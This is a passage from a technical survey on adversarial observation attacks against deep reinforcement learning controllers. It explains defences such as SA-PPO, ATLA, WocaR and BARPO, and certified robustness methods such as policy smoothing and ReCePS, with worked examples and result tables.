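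A control policy has to discover good actions from rewards, whereas a classifier is given the correct label however the image is perturbed. If an attack during training makes a robot fall within a few steps, the policy gains almost no experience of walking. An attack can disrupt learning in this way and still be too weak to prepare the policy well for stronger attackers. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues trained with the critic-based attack, which minimises V(ŝ). That is the wrong quantity to minimise, so the policy got little practice with the most harmful observations.

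Some attacked observations also look the same as clean ones that call for a different action. If an attacker erases a pedestrian from a frame, the road looks clear, and training on the collision that follows pushes the policy to brake on clear roads. More training cannot fix this if the policy reads only the current frame, because it cannot tell an erased pedestrian from an empty road.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) covers policies trained under safety constraints. Adversarial training still protected them inconsistently, while a penalty like SA-PPO's reduced the safety cost under attack.

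### When no policy is best in every state

Two theorems in the 2020 paper limit what any training method can achieve. Theorem 3 shows that, under attack, there can be a random policy that no deterministic policy matches in every state. Theorem 4 shows that there may be no policy, random or deterministic, that is best in every state.

Both proofs use the ring of three states from the first section. The agent earns a reward of 1 for moving on from the first state or for staying in the second or third. The attacker can make any state look like any other. A deterministic policy assigns "stay" or "move on" to each of the three observations, so there are eight such policies. The table gives their values under the strongest attacker, with γ = 0.99.

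| Policy | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Each of the six that stay on some observations and move on for others | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose at random with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The six mixed policies earn nothing because the attacker can always show an observation that triggers the wrong action, which is staying in the first state and moving on in the other two. The policy that always moves on ignores its observations, so the attacker can't influence it, but it earns a reward only once per lap. No deterministic policy reaches 50 in all three states, which proves Theorem 3.

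For Theorem 4, a policy that was best in every state would have to match the 100 that "always stay" earns in the second and third states, so it would have to stay whenever it observed either of them. It would also have to earn more than 0 in the first state, so it would sometimes have to move on when it observed that state. But the attacker could then show the first state when the true state was the second, and the policy would sometimes move on and lose the reward. Therefore, no policy is best in every state.

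Training algorithms can still aim for a good average over starting states. If episodes start equally often in each state, the policy that always stays averages 67 and the random policy averages 50. If every episode starts in the first state, the random policy is better, because it still averages 50 while the policy that always stays gets 0. The theorems apply to policies without memory. The conflict disappears if, as Li, Zhang and colleagues assume, no permitted observation has a different best action from the true state.

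### Penalising changes of action

The random policy loses nothing under attack because its action probabilities are the same for every observation. Theorem 5 of the 2020 paper generalises this. It limits the loss in value by how far an attacker can shift the action probabilities:

max over s of [V_clean(s) − V_attacked(s)] ≤ α × max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D_TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

with α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × max |R|

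D_TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. It is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if no action has a nonzero probability in both. The constant α depends on the discount factor and the largest reward, but not on the policy.

In practice, the bound is far too loose to guarantee a return, but it helps in choosing what to reduce during training. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, α is 19,802. No policy can lose more than 100 in value under those rewards, so the bound is informative only if the attacker can shift the probabilities by at most about 0.005.

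SA-PPO does this by adding a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss = PPO loss + κ × ½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of d(s, ŝ)

Here d(s, ŝ) is the change in the policy's mean action that the maximal action difference attack maximises. In effect, each update attacks the policy at the states it has just visited and adjusts the network to make those attacks less effective. The weight κ sets the importance of the penalty relative to return. The penalty follows the theorem only loosely, because it replaces total variation with the more convenient KL divergence and sums over visited states instead of taking the maximum over all states.

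Finding the maximum over ŝ takes the most computation. Zhang and colleagues either search with noisy gradient steps, which can miss the worst observation, or use a convex relaxation. The relaxation replaces the network's nonlinear functions with linear bounds and computes an upper bound on d over all of B(s). Since the true maximum can't exceed this upper bound, training the policy to lower the bound also limits the maximum. Computing the relaxation takes a constant factor longer than an ordinary pass through the network.

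The noisy-gradient version gave the better attacked returns with PPO:

| Task | Ordinary PPO, clean | Ordinary PPO, lowest attacked | SA-PPO, clean | SA-PPO, lowest attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

The clean return rose on all three tasks, most clearly on Humanoid, so a smoothness penalty doesn't always reduce performance. For DDPG, an algorithm whose policies output a single action instead of a distribution, the penalty applies to the distance between the actions for s and ŝ. On the pole-balancing task, robust Sarsa had cut an ordinary policy's return from 1,000 to 92. The relaxed version kept a return of 1,000, and the noisy-gradient version kept 423.

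For DQN policies, SA-DQN penalises observations that could change which action ranks first:

penalty = Σₛ max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

The action a* is the one the network chooses on the true observation, and c is a small margin. If a* is "brake" and c is 1, the penalty applies until braking scores at least 1 higher than every other action on every permitted frame. The penalty protects a* even if it is a bad action. SA-DQN trained with convex relaxation scored 30 on Freeway both with and without a PGD attack, which had cut an ordinary policy's return from 34 to 0.

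The 2020 attacks were partly adaptive, because Zhang and colleagues computed gradients on the finished robot policies and trained new critics for robust Sarsa, but none of the attacks used a trained attacker. In 2021, trained attackers lowered the return of an SA-PPO Hopper policy from 3,705 to 1,076. The penalty also has a limit that a larger κ can't remove, because a smooth network can still follow a strategy that leaves no room for error. When Zhang and colleagues kept raising κ on Hopper, the return under attack never matched that of their best policies trained against an attacker, and the clean return had fallen to 1,436 by the time κ reached 1.0.

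*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) combines SA-PPO's penalty with training observations perturbed by FGSM or PGD, adds a smoothness term, and releases the checkpoint that performs best under attack instead of the one with the best clean return. It computes the training perturbations on a frozen, previously trained network. This makes training more stable than computing them on the network being trained, but the policy may learn to resist perturbations suited to the frozen network rather than to itself. Testers should therefore compute new attacks on the released policy instead of reusing the ones used to select the checkpoint.

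### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), from the 2021 paper, trains the policy and an attacker network together:

1. Freeze the attacker, run the policy under attack, and update the policy with the rewards it receives.
2. Freeze the policy, run it under attack again, and update the attacker with the negative of those rewards.
3. Repeat until training ends.

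In the first step, the policy learns from the perturbed observations it acted on. Zhang and colleagues found that training on the true states instead gave worse results. They updated the policy and the adversary once each per round, so ATLA needed about twice as many environment steps as ordinary PPO for the same number of policy updates.

The table gives their results for Hopper (ε = 0.075) and Ant (ε = 0.15). "Lowest" is the lowest average return under six attacks, including attackers trained from scratch against each finished policy. The tests were therefore adaptive, and each policy faced hundreds of attackers.

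| Training method | Hopper, clean | Hopper, lowest | Ant, clean | Ant, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 | 636 | 5,687 | −872 |
| Adversarial training with the critic-based attack | 2,755 | 291 | 3,469 | −672 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 | 1,076 | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| ATLA, feedforward network | 2,559 | 976 | 4,894 | 33 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 | 784 | 5,696 | −513 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 | 1,224 | 5,612 | 716 |
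| ATLA with memory and SA-PPO-style penalty | 3,291 | 1,772 | 5,359 | 3,765 |

Critic-based adversarial training made the Hopper policy less robust than no defence: it earned 291, while the undefended policy earned 636. ATLA with a feedforward network, which has no memory, also did poorly on Ant, where it earned 33 under the strongest attack and SA-PPO earned 2,511. Zhang and colleagues write that this version of ATLA beats SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but in their results SA-PPO scored higher on both, with 1,076 to 976 on Hopper and 2,908 to 2,213 on Walker2d. The learned attacker helped most when combined with memory and the penalty.

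Training against an attacker network helped little on Ant, possibly because Ant's 111 inputs give the attacker far more directions to search than Hopper's do. A penalty computed from gradients covers these directions more easily.

PA-AD later lowered the score of the same kind of Ant policy from 3,765 to 220, which suggests that the policy had learned to resist the attacks its trainers could find but remained vulnerable to a stronger one. The Hopper results of Sun and colleagues showed that training against PA-AD has the same weakness.

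*TCRL* (2026) applies adversarial training with temporally coupled perturbations to policies that must earn a high return while keeping a safety cost low. To counter the attack, it adds one constraint based on that cost and two on the reward signal.

### What memory adds

Memory lets a policy check a reading against earlier ones. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s towards a parked lorry and measures the distance ten times a second. The reading should fall by 1 m per step, so a rise from 30 m to 32 m must be an error. A policy that receives only the current reading of 32 m cannot detect this.

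ATLA uses an LSTM for memory, a network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. In the gridworld from the first section, the attacker was fixed, and a solver computed how to use past observations and moves. The LSTM has to learn this from training runs under attack, with gradients propagated back through up to 100 steps.

Memory helps little if the policy was not trained under attack. On HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO with an LSTM fell to −886, below the −660 of PPO without one, while ATLA with an LSTM kept 2,485. By training under attack, the network learns which inconsistencies matter. But a real attacker can adapt and exploit what the memory has learned. For example, if the attacker increases the distance error by 0.1 m per step, the reading falls by 0.9 m instead of 1 m, which is much harder to notice than a jump. An attacker can also corrupt the memory itself, as the attacks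 on world models showed.

### Estimating the worst case during training

Training an attacker is slow, so some methods instead calculate what an attacker could achieve. RADIAL, by Oikarinen and colleagues, uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each input with the range of values an attacker could give it and passes these ranges through the network. For the three-number driving policy with weights (1, −2, 0.5), the sum on the true observation is 0.2. At ε = 0.06, an attacker can change the sum by up to 0.21 in either direction, so its range is −0.01 to 0.41. Because this range includes negative values, an attacker could make the car brake. In a deep network, the ranges become too wide because the calculation assumes the worst case for every number at once, even if no single observation could produce them all.

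For DQN, RADIAL penalises overlap between the range of the best action and the ranges of worse ones, with more weight on actions that are much worse. Suppose the network rates "left" at 10, with a lower bound of 8, and "right" at 9, with an upper bound of 11. The ranges overlap by 3 and the ratings differ by 1, so the penalty, leaving out a safety margin, is 3 × 1 = 3. If "stop" is rated 2 and its upper bound is 9, the overlap is only 1, but the ratings differ by 8, so the penalty is 1 × 8 = 8. SA-DQN's penalty depends on how far another action could overtake the best one, without weighting for how much worse that action is.

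WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning, 2022) also looks ahead to later attacks. It uses bounds to find A_adv(s), the set of actions that some permitted observation might trigger in state s, and trains a separate critic to satisfy

Q_worst(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ × min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′)]

In the junction example from the section on attacks, an attacker can hide the motorway exit, so WocaR's critic assigns a value of 0 to the motorway and 6 to the back road. Training then favours the back road. A smoothness penalty alone would not produce this change of strategy. WocaR also applies such a penalty, with more weight in states where a wrong action would do more harm. When the bounds are loose, A_adv contains actions no attacker could cause, and the policy becomes too cautious.

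CAR-DQN is based on a theorem by Li, Zhang and colleagues that a small average error in the network's estimates is not enough for robustness. It computes each training error at the worst observation in B(s) and gives most weight to the largest errors in the batch. It can't compute the largest error over all states, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't fully apply. Testers should attack such value-based policies with PA-AD as well as PGD, because a defended RoadRunner policy looked far stronger than it was when tested with PGD alone.

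Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) give the best comparison for PPO in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. They trained 17 policies per method, reported the median policy, and used six attacks, including the directly trained attacker and PA-AD. Each cell gives the clean return, then the lowest return under attack.

| Task | SA-PPO | RADIAL | WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|
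| Hopper | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,254 / 993 | 3,629 / 1,171 |
| Walker2d | 4,875 / 997 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,226 / 1,064 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,723 / 2,270 |
| Ant | 5,367 / 2,355 | 4,358 / 2,364 | 4,069 / 1,830 |

None of the three methods is consistently the most robust. The oldest, SA-PPO, is best on Hopper, and its differences from the best method on Walker2d and Ant could be due to chance. A trained attacker produced the lowest return in 10 of the 12 cases. Without the two trained attackers, WocaR's lowest return on Walker2d would have been 3,358 instead of 1,064.

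### Training several policies

In alternating training, the policy learns to beat the current attacker but may lose its ability to beat an earlier one, so the two sides can cycle through the same strategies. GRAD, the defence that Liang and colleagues developed for temporally coupled perturbations, avoids this by keeping old policies and attackers. In each round, it measures how well each policy performs against each attacker and finds the best random mixture for each side. It then trains a new policy against the mixture of attackers and a new attacker against the mixture of policies, and adds both to the collection.

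These invented returns show why a mixture can help:

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 100 | 20 |
| Policy 2 | 20 | 100 |

Either policy alone guarantees only 20. Choosing one of them at random for each episode guarantees an average of 60 against these two attackers, much as randomness helped in the three-state ring. The guarantee fails if the attacker can tell which policy is in use and respond during the episode.

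Liang and colleagues tested GRAD adaptively, by training new attackers against the finished defence. GRAD takes more computation than ATLA because it trains a new policy and a new attacker in every round, and the number of pairings to measure grows with the square of the number of rounds.

PROTECTED, which Liu, Deng and colleagues proposed in 2024, also trains several policies but chooses between them after deployment. It discards a policy if another one, or a mixture of others, does at least as well against every attacker. During use, it tries the remaining policies and shifts towards those that earn higher returns. A system that is rarely attacked therefore doesn't have to use the most cautious policy all the time. But the system must be able to measure its return and survive early mistakes, so the method suits a recommendation service better than a car. An adaptive attacker could wait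 to attack until PROTECTED settles on a policy that performs well without attacks, and tests should include that case.

### Detecting and removing perturbations

A detector tries to recognise tampering so that the system can respond. For example, Havens and colleagues proposed a master policy in 2018 that detects an attacker and switches between several sub-policies. False alarms matter more in control than in classification because decisions are so frequent. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean observations raises about ten false alarms in a 1,000-step episode. The response can also do more harm than the attack, as it did for several of the input filters in RoAd-RL.

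A denoiser estimates the true observation. Recent denoisers use diffusion models, networks that learn to turn noise into realistic data by removing a little noise at a time. DMBP (diffusion model-based predictor) was designed for policies that learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes. It estimates the current state from the perturbed observation, earlier actions and its own earlier estimates, then passes the result to the policy, which needs no retraining. Each step of use takes more computation, because the diffusion model has to run several times before the policy can act.

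DP-DQN combines a diffusion model with cautious decisions. The model removes noise from the image, and a second component keeps a set of true states that are consistent with recent observations, called the belief. The policy chooses the action whose worst value over this set is highest:

a = argmax over a of min over s in the belief of Q(s, a)

Suppose a pedestrian was visible a moment ago and the present frame shows a clear road. The belief may then include both a clear road and a road with a pedestrian on it. Driving on is worth 100 if the road is clear and −100 if it isn't, while braking is worth 99 in both cases, so the car brakes. If the attacker erases the pedestrian from the first frame onward, the belief contains only the clear road and the car drives on. If the belief is too broad, the car may brake whenever a pedestrian is conceivable.

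Like any filter, a denoiser can look much stronger than it is if the tester computes an attack on the policy alone. An adaptive attack treats the denoiser and policy as one system, either by computing gradients through both or by training an attacker that observes only the resulting rewards. Diffusion-based defences failed against SHIFT, a later attack that changes observations realistically instead of adding noise. A denoiser also provides no proof of robustness, which randomised smoothing obtains by deliberately adding noise.

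### The price in clean return

Many of these defences lower the clean return, so an owner who expects few attacks gets a lower return most of the time. Li, Zhang and colleagues had argued that this loss is avoidable in principle, because the best policy without attacks is also the most robust one if perturbations can't change the best action. Li, Lv and colleagues investigated why training doesn't find that policy. They compared ordinary PPO with adversarially robust policy optimisation (ARPO), a version that directly maximises the return under the strongest attacker. The table also includes their remedy, bilevel ARPO (BARPO). Each cell gives the clean return, then the lowest return under the same six attacks.

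| Task | Ordinary PPO | ARPO | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

On Ant, ARPO loses only 61 points under attack, but its clean return is less than a third of ordinary PPO's. Li, Lv and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the training objective. Gradient training stops when no small change to the policy improves the objective, and the resulting policy may not be the best one. Ordinary PPO tends to stop at policies with high but fragile returns.

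The strongest attacker lowers the objective slightly for robust policies and greatly for fragile ones. The fragile policies then form deep valleys in the objective between robust policies, so training that starts near a mediocre robust policy can't reach a better one without first getting worse. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, training from about a third of the starting policies ended at such a poor solution.

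BARPO trains the policy to maximise its return against a less destructive attacker, which uses the maximal action difference attack instead of minimising the return. The full method also mixes in the ordinary PPO objective. Without it, BARPO's clean return was still 75% to 156% higher than ARPO's, and its lowest return under attack was 4% to 209% higher. Adding the PPO objective to ARPO instead was less effective. On Ant, that combination's lowest return under attack was 1,185, compared with 2,825 for BARPO.

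BARPO's test results support it more firmly than its theory does. Li, Lv and colleagues prove that when an attacker lowers the value by gradient steps, the damage is at least proportional to the resulting change in action probabilities, provided that change is small. But BARPO's attacker maximises that change without regard to value, and a large change of action can be harmless. The tests were adaptive, since they included attackers trained against the finished policies. BARPO clearly leads SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR on Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, but its lead over SA-PPO on Hopper is 54 points, which could be chance. No later attack has yet pushed BARPO's scores below those in its original tests, as PA-AD did with ATLA's.

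When perturbations change the best action, better training can't eliminate the loss in performance on clean observations. A policy that takes the back road at the junction loses 4 on every clean journey, however well it is trained.

### Training attacks that leave the task solvable

How much clean return to give up should depend on how likely attacks are. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, express this choice as a number, α (unrelated to the constant in Theorem 5). Their starting point is that some attacks make a task impossible. If a robot must cross a narrow bridge and the attacker destroys its observations there, no policy can cross, so there is nothing to learn from training on that attack. The same attack in an open field does little harm.

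They call an attack α-reward-preserving if, for every state and action, a policy adapted to the attack could still obtain

Q_attack ≥ Q_worst + α (Q_clean − Q_worst)

where Q_clean and Q_worst are the best returns available without an attack and under the worst permitted one. If these are 100 and 20, an attack with α = 0.6 must leave at least 68 within reach. At α = 1 the attacker can do no harm, and at α = 0 the full worst case is allowed.

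The value of α also determines when a policy should prefer a safer route. At the junction, suppose no policy can find the exit once the attacker hides it. The motorway is then worth at least 0 + 10α under the strongest permitted attack, and the back road is worth 6. If the attacker reduces the motorway's value to that minimum, the best policy takes the back road when α is below 0.6 and the motorway when it is above.

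Neural network training can only approximate this definition, because nobody knows the best policy adapted to each attack. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues substitute a slowly updated copy of the policy. A gradient attack sets the direction of each perturbation, and a critic estimates the return for 40 possible sizes, each 0.75 times the one before. The method finds the largest size that keeps the estimated return above the limit, then draws a random size that usually falls below that maximum. Perturbations therefore shrink in critical states and grow where the policy can recover. Errors in the critic or the copied policy can still let through an attack that makes the task impossible.

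In one experiment, HalfCheetah policies that had already learned to run were fine-tuned for 30 million steps each. Policies trained at one fixed attack strength were robust near that strength but much less so at weaker or stronger ones. Drawing the strength at random during training made policies robust across a wider range. Reward-preserving training with α = 0.6 did better than both methods at every attack strength tested, and its policies also earned a higher return when their observations were not perturbed.

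That is a useful warning about any defence tested only at its training budget, but the evidence for the method is limited. The main comparison covers one task and three training seeds, and it uses the same one-step gradient attack for training and testing. It omits directly trained attackers and PA-AD, which exposed weaknesses in most of the older defences.

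## Proving a lower bound on performance under attack

However many attacks a tester runs, a stronger one may lower the return further, as PA-AD did with the SA-PPO policy for Walker2d. A certificate is a proved lower bound on performance under every attack within a stated perturbation set, including attacks nobody has tried. It can fail only if the proof or the code contains a mistake. The true worst case lies between the certificate and the lowest return measured under attack.

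### Certificates for one action

The earliest certificates for deep reinforcement learning covered single decisions. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) introduced CARRL, a method for policies that rate each action, such as DQN. If the attacker's budget is ε, the true observation must lie within ε of the one the policy receives. CARRL passes this range through the network to compute a lower bound on each action's rating, then picks the action with the highest lower bound.

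Suppose the network rates driving on at 100 and braking at 99. Some observation within ε of the one received puts a pedestrian close enough that the rating of driving on drops to −100, while the rating of braking stays at 95 or above for all observations in that range. An ordinary DQN policy drives on, but CARRL brakes. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer version of the work, handles inputs with different scales and reports better robustness to attackers and sensor noise in pole balancing and simulated pedestrian avoidance.

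CARRL's guarantee applies to the network's own ratings. If the network's rating of 95 for braking is wrong, the guarantee is wrong by the same amount. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) make this criticism in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* and bound the actual reward instead.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, calculate how large a perturbation must be before it could change an action. They add random noise to many copies of the observation and average the network's ratings over the copies. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each input. They then rescale the averages so that 0 is the lowest possible rating and 1 the highest. If q₁ is the rescaled rating of the best action and q₂ that of the runner-up, no perturbation with an L2 size up to

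r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

can change the action. This r is the certified radius. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For example, Φ(1.645) = 0.95, so Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645.

If σ is 0.1 and ratings range from −100 to 100, the averaged ratings on a clear road might be 90 for driving on and 89 for braking, which gives a radius of 0.002. With a pedestrian ahead, they might be 89 for braking and −80 for driving on, which gives a radius of 0.14. More noise makes the averaged ratings change more slowly, but it also brings the ratings of different actions closer together, so the best σ depends on the task.

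The averages come from a finite number of noisy copies, so Wu and colleagues subtract an allowance for sampling error. Each decision requires many passes through the network, which takes a lot of computation for large models. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend smoothing to models that generate text, for example by treating a response as one of a fixed list of robot commands. They report that using a hundredth to a thousandth of the usual number of samples reduces the certified radius only slightly.

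### Why certified actions don't add up to a certified return

If no permitted perturbation can change any action in any state the policy might reach, an attacker can't lower the return. This guarantee can fail if the attacker can change even one action, because the policy may then enter states it would never have visited otherwise, where certificates computed along the original trajectory don't apply.

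A policy with certificates for 98% of its decisions can have 20 uncertified steps in a 1,000-step episode. If two actions are possible at each of those steps, there are about a million (2²⁰) sequences of actions, and each may lead to new states with further uncertified decisions. CROP searches these branches for the lowest total reward. When there are few branches, this gives a guaranteed lower bound on the episode's total reward, but the number of branches can grow exponentially.

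Certifying every action is also stricter than necessary. On the clear road, the two actions are almost equally good, so the certified radius is tiny but a wrong choice loses only one point. Kumar and colleagues give the example of Pong, where the paddle's movements matter far more when the ball is approaching than when it is moving away. They therefore certify the total reward directly and allow individual actions to change.

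### Policy smoothing, step by step

Their method, policy smoothing, treats the policy and the environment as a black box and needs only sampled episodes:

1. Choose a noise level σ, and train the policy with Gaussian noise of that size added to its observations.
2. Run m episodes without an attacker, drawing new noise at every step, and record the returns.
3. Choose a return threshold and count the share of episodes that reach it. Subtract an allowance for sampling error and call the result p.
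4. Under any attack with a total L2 size of at most B over the episode, the probability of reaching the threshold is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The policy must keep adding the same noise when it is in use. It needs only one noisy copy of each observation, so smoothing barely slows the choice of action.

The guarantee works because the noise hides the perturbation. The noisy input follows a bell curve centred on the true value, and an attacker who shifts the input by B moves the whole curve by B. If B is small compared with the noise's standard deviation σ, the two curves overlap so much that most noisy inputs could have come from either. In the worst case, the policy succeeds whenever the noise is below some threshold and fails above it, and the attacker pushes the input towards failure. A 95% success rate without the attack puts that threshold at 1.645σ. A shift of σ leaves a margin of 0.645σ,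 so the guaranteed success rate is Φ(0.645), or about 74%. A shift of 2σ makes the margin −0.355σ and reduces the guaranteed rate to about 36%.

These figures assume the true success rate is known to be 95%. When the rate is estimated from m episodes, Kumar and colleagues use an allowance of √(ln(2/α)/2m) for sampling error, where 1 − α is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, the allowance is 0.014 for 10,000 episodes and 0.136 for 100. The last column of the table uses invented returns, with 80% of noisy episodes earning 100, 15% earning 60 and 5% earning nothing.

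| Budget B | Guarantee if 95% is exact | If 95% of 10,000 episodes succeed | If 95% of 100 episodes succeed | Guaranteed average return, without allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 94% | 81% | 89 |
| 0.5σ | 87% | 85% | 65% | 78 |
| σ | 74% | 70% | 46% | 62 |
| 2σ | 36% | 32% | 13% | 27 |
| 3σ | 9% | 7% | 2% | 6 |

To bound the average return, the tester applies the formula at every threshold to get the guaranteed share of episodes that reach it. The tester then multiplies each share by the increase from the previous threshold, starting from zero, and adds the results. In the example, 95% of episodes earn at least 60 and 80% earn at least 100. At B = σ the guaranteed shares are 74% and 44%, so the average is at least 60 × 0.74 + 40 × 0.44, or about 62. If returns can be negative, the tester also needs the lowest return the task allows, because an attacker might produce outcomes worse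 than any in the sample.

The bound applies to any outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as finishing an episode without a collision, not just to whether the return exceeds a threshold. If the true rate of collision-free episodes under noise is 99.9%, an attack with B = σ can't bring it below about 98%, though the collision rate could still rise from 0.1% to 1.8%.

CROP also has a bound on average return, but it is much looser. It relies on a limit to how fast the average can change as the perturbation grows. Under that limit, a total perturbation of σ could lower the average by 80% of the range of possible returns, which would reduce the guarantee in the example from 62 to about 9.

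### An attacker who reacts to earlier steps

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the corresponding result for image classifiers in 2019, but their proof doesn't carry over directly to a policy. An attacker targeting a classifier chooses one perturbation without knowing the noise, which shifts the bell curve without changing its shape. During an episode, the policy's actions can reveal some of the noise, and the attacker can use this to choose the next perturbation.

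For example, suppose the car brakes if noise raises the first observation and drives on if noise lowers it. The attacker watches the car, then pushes the second observation up if the car braked and down if it drove on. Over many episodes, half of the bell curve formed by the noise values at the two steps moves one way and half moves the other, which changes the curve's shape. The standard proof compares two curves of the same shape, so it doesn't cover this attacker.

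Kumar and colleagues repair the proof by replacing this attacker with simpler ones, without making the worst case any better for the policy:

1. They remove any randomness in the attacker's choices. An attacker who chooses at random does no more damage than one who always makes the most harmful of those choices.
2. They make the attacker use the whole budget by enlarging the last perturbation.
3. They merge the last two perturbations. Once everything up to the earlier of the two steps is fixed, the amount left for the later step is fixed too. The noise has the same spread in every direction, so the worst case depends only on the combined size of the two perturbations. The attacker might as well put all of it into one number at the earlier step.
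4. They repeat the merging until the whole budget falls on the first number of the first observation.

The resulting attacker puts its whole budget into the first number, so it has nothing to react to, and the one-dimensional calculation above gives the bound. This would usually be a poor attack on a real policy. The proof shows only that no attacker, on any policy and task with the same success rate under noise, can do more damage than this one could in the worst case. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which the attack reaches the bound exactly, so nobody can improve the formula without assuming more about the policy or the task.

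### What a budget for the whole episode permits

The budget B limits the L2 size of all the perturbations in an episode taken together:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖²) ≤ B

An attacker who spreads the budget B evenly over T steps can use B/√T at each step. With B = 0.2 and T = 1,000, that is about 0.006 per step. If the attacker spreads this amount evenly over the pixels of an 84 by 84 frame with brightness from 0 to 1, each pixel changes by about a fiftieth of a grey level. The attacker can also use the whole budget on one frame, which is enough to change 2,601 of its 7,056 pixels by a full grey level, and leave every other frame unchanged.

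Most attacks described so far have a budget that resets at every step. For three of those budgets, the table shows the total that a certificate would have to cover over 1,000 steps.

| Attack at every step | Largest L2 change per step | Total over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ε = 0.075 | 0.25 | 7.9 |
| Ant, ε = 0.15 | 1.58 | 50 |
| One 84 by 84 frame, one grey level | 0.33 | 10.4 |

A certified budget of 0.2 is a fiftieth of the budget that the one-grey-level attack needs. To guarantee a success rate of even 74% against that attack, starting from 95%, the policy would have to work with noise of σ = 10.4. Pixel brightness runs only from 0 to 1, so that much noise would make the image unrecognisable.

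Certificates are more useful for short episodes. Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on CartPole (balancing a pole), Mountain Car (getting a car to the top of a hill), a single round of Pong lasting about 100 steps, and the first 250 steps of Freeway. They ran 10,000 episodes of each, which at their reported speed takes just over an hour for the Pong round and almost four hours for Freeway. On CartPole and the Pong round, the smoothed policy's guaranteed return was higher at some attack budgets than the return an unprotected policy earned under an actual attack.

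The method failed on a full game of Pong, in which the first player to score 21 points wins. The proof allows for tasks in which one early perturbation ruins every later reward, but a lost point in Pong has little effect on the next round. An attacker who wants to disrupt every round needs a total budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The noise would have to grow at the same rate for the guarantee to cover that budget, but the policy can't tolerate more noise just because the game is longer.

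These experiments also assume that the attacker alters each frame only once, when it first arrives, so the certificates don't cover an attacker who can rewrite earlier frames.

### Bounding the average return by optimisation

In *ReCePS*, Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2023) calculate a lower bound on the average return without applying a formula at each threshold. The set of episode distributions that an attack could produce is too complicated to search, so they replace it with a larger, simpler set that contains every distribution within a certain distance of the attack-free one. The lowest average return in the larger set can't exceed the lowest in the original set, so it is a valid bound.

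The distance is an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. This turns the search over distributions into a convex optimisation problem with only two unknown numbers. Mu and colleagues find those numbers from 1,000 noisy episodes, then run another 10,000 to compute the bound at 99% confidence. Using new episodes keeps chance features of the first sample from biasing the bound. Any permitted values of the two numbers give a valid bound, so a poor choice only loosens it.

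For an L1 budget of ε over the episode, an attack can change the distribution of episodes by at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1 in total variation distance. At ε = σ this is 0.38, so in the worst case 38% of episodes move from the highest return to the lowest. In the example with an average of 89, the guarantee would be about 51. The policy-smoothing bound of 62 is better and also holds here, because the L2 size of a perturbation never exceeds its L1 size. Certifying L1 budgets in this way therefore adds little to policy smoothing.

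For L2 budgets, Mu and colleagues report higher bounds for ReCePS than for policy smoothing on CartPole and Freeway, especially on Freeway at larger budgets. The advantage shrinks as σ grows. A large gain is hard to explain, because both methods use only the sampled returns and the policy-smoothing formula is already the best possible for each threshold. A task in which the return falls steadily as the first noise value rises would reach the bound at every threshold at once. ReCePS could still lose less to sampling error or to a coarse choice of thresholds, but a gain beyond that would suggest a mistake in one of the calculations.

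ReCePS can also certify a policy against an attacker who changes a limited number of its actions, which is a different threat from altered observations.

### Training for a higher bound

Certificates often start low because noise makes the policy worse even without an attack, and they fall quickly as the attack budget grows. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) found that earlier smoothed policies had low clean returns and that weak tests had overestimated their robustness. It introduced a stronger attack designed for smoothed policies and new training methods for DQN and PPO. Under the strongest attack, the resulting policies earned 2.52 and 1.80 times as much as the best earlier smoothed policies. These figures compare returns under attack, so they are weak evidence of how high the proved bounds are.

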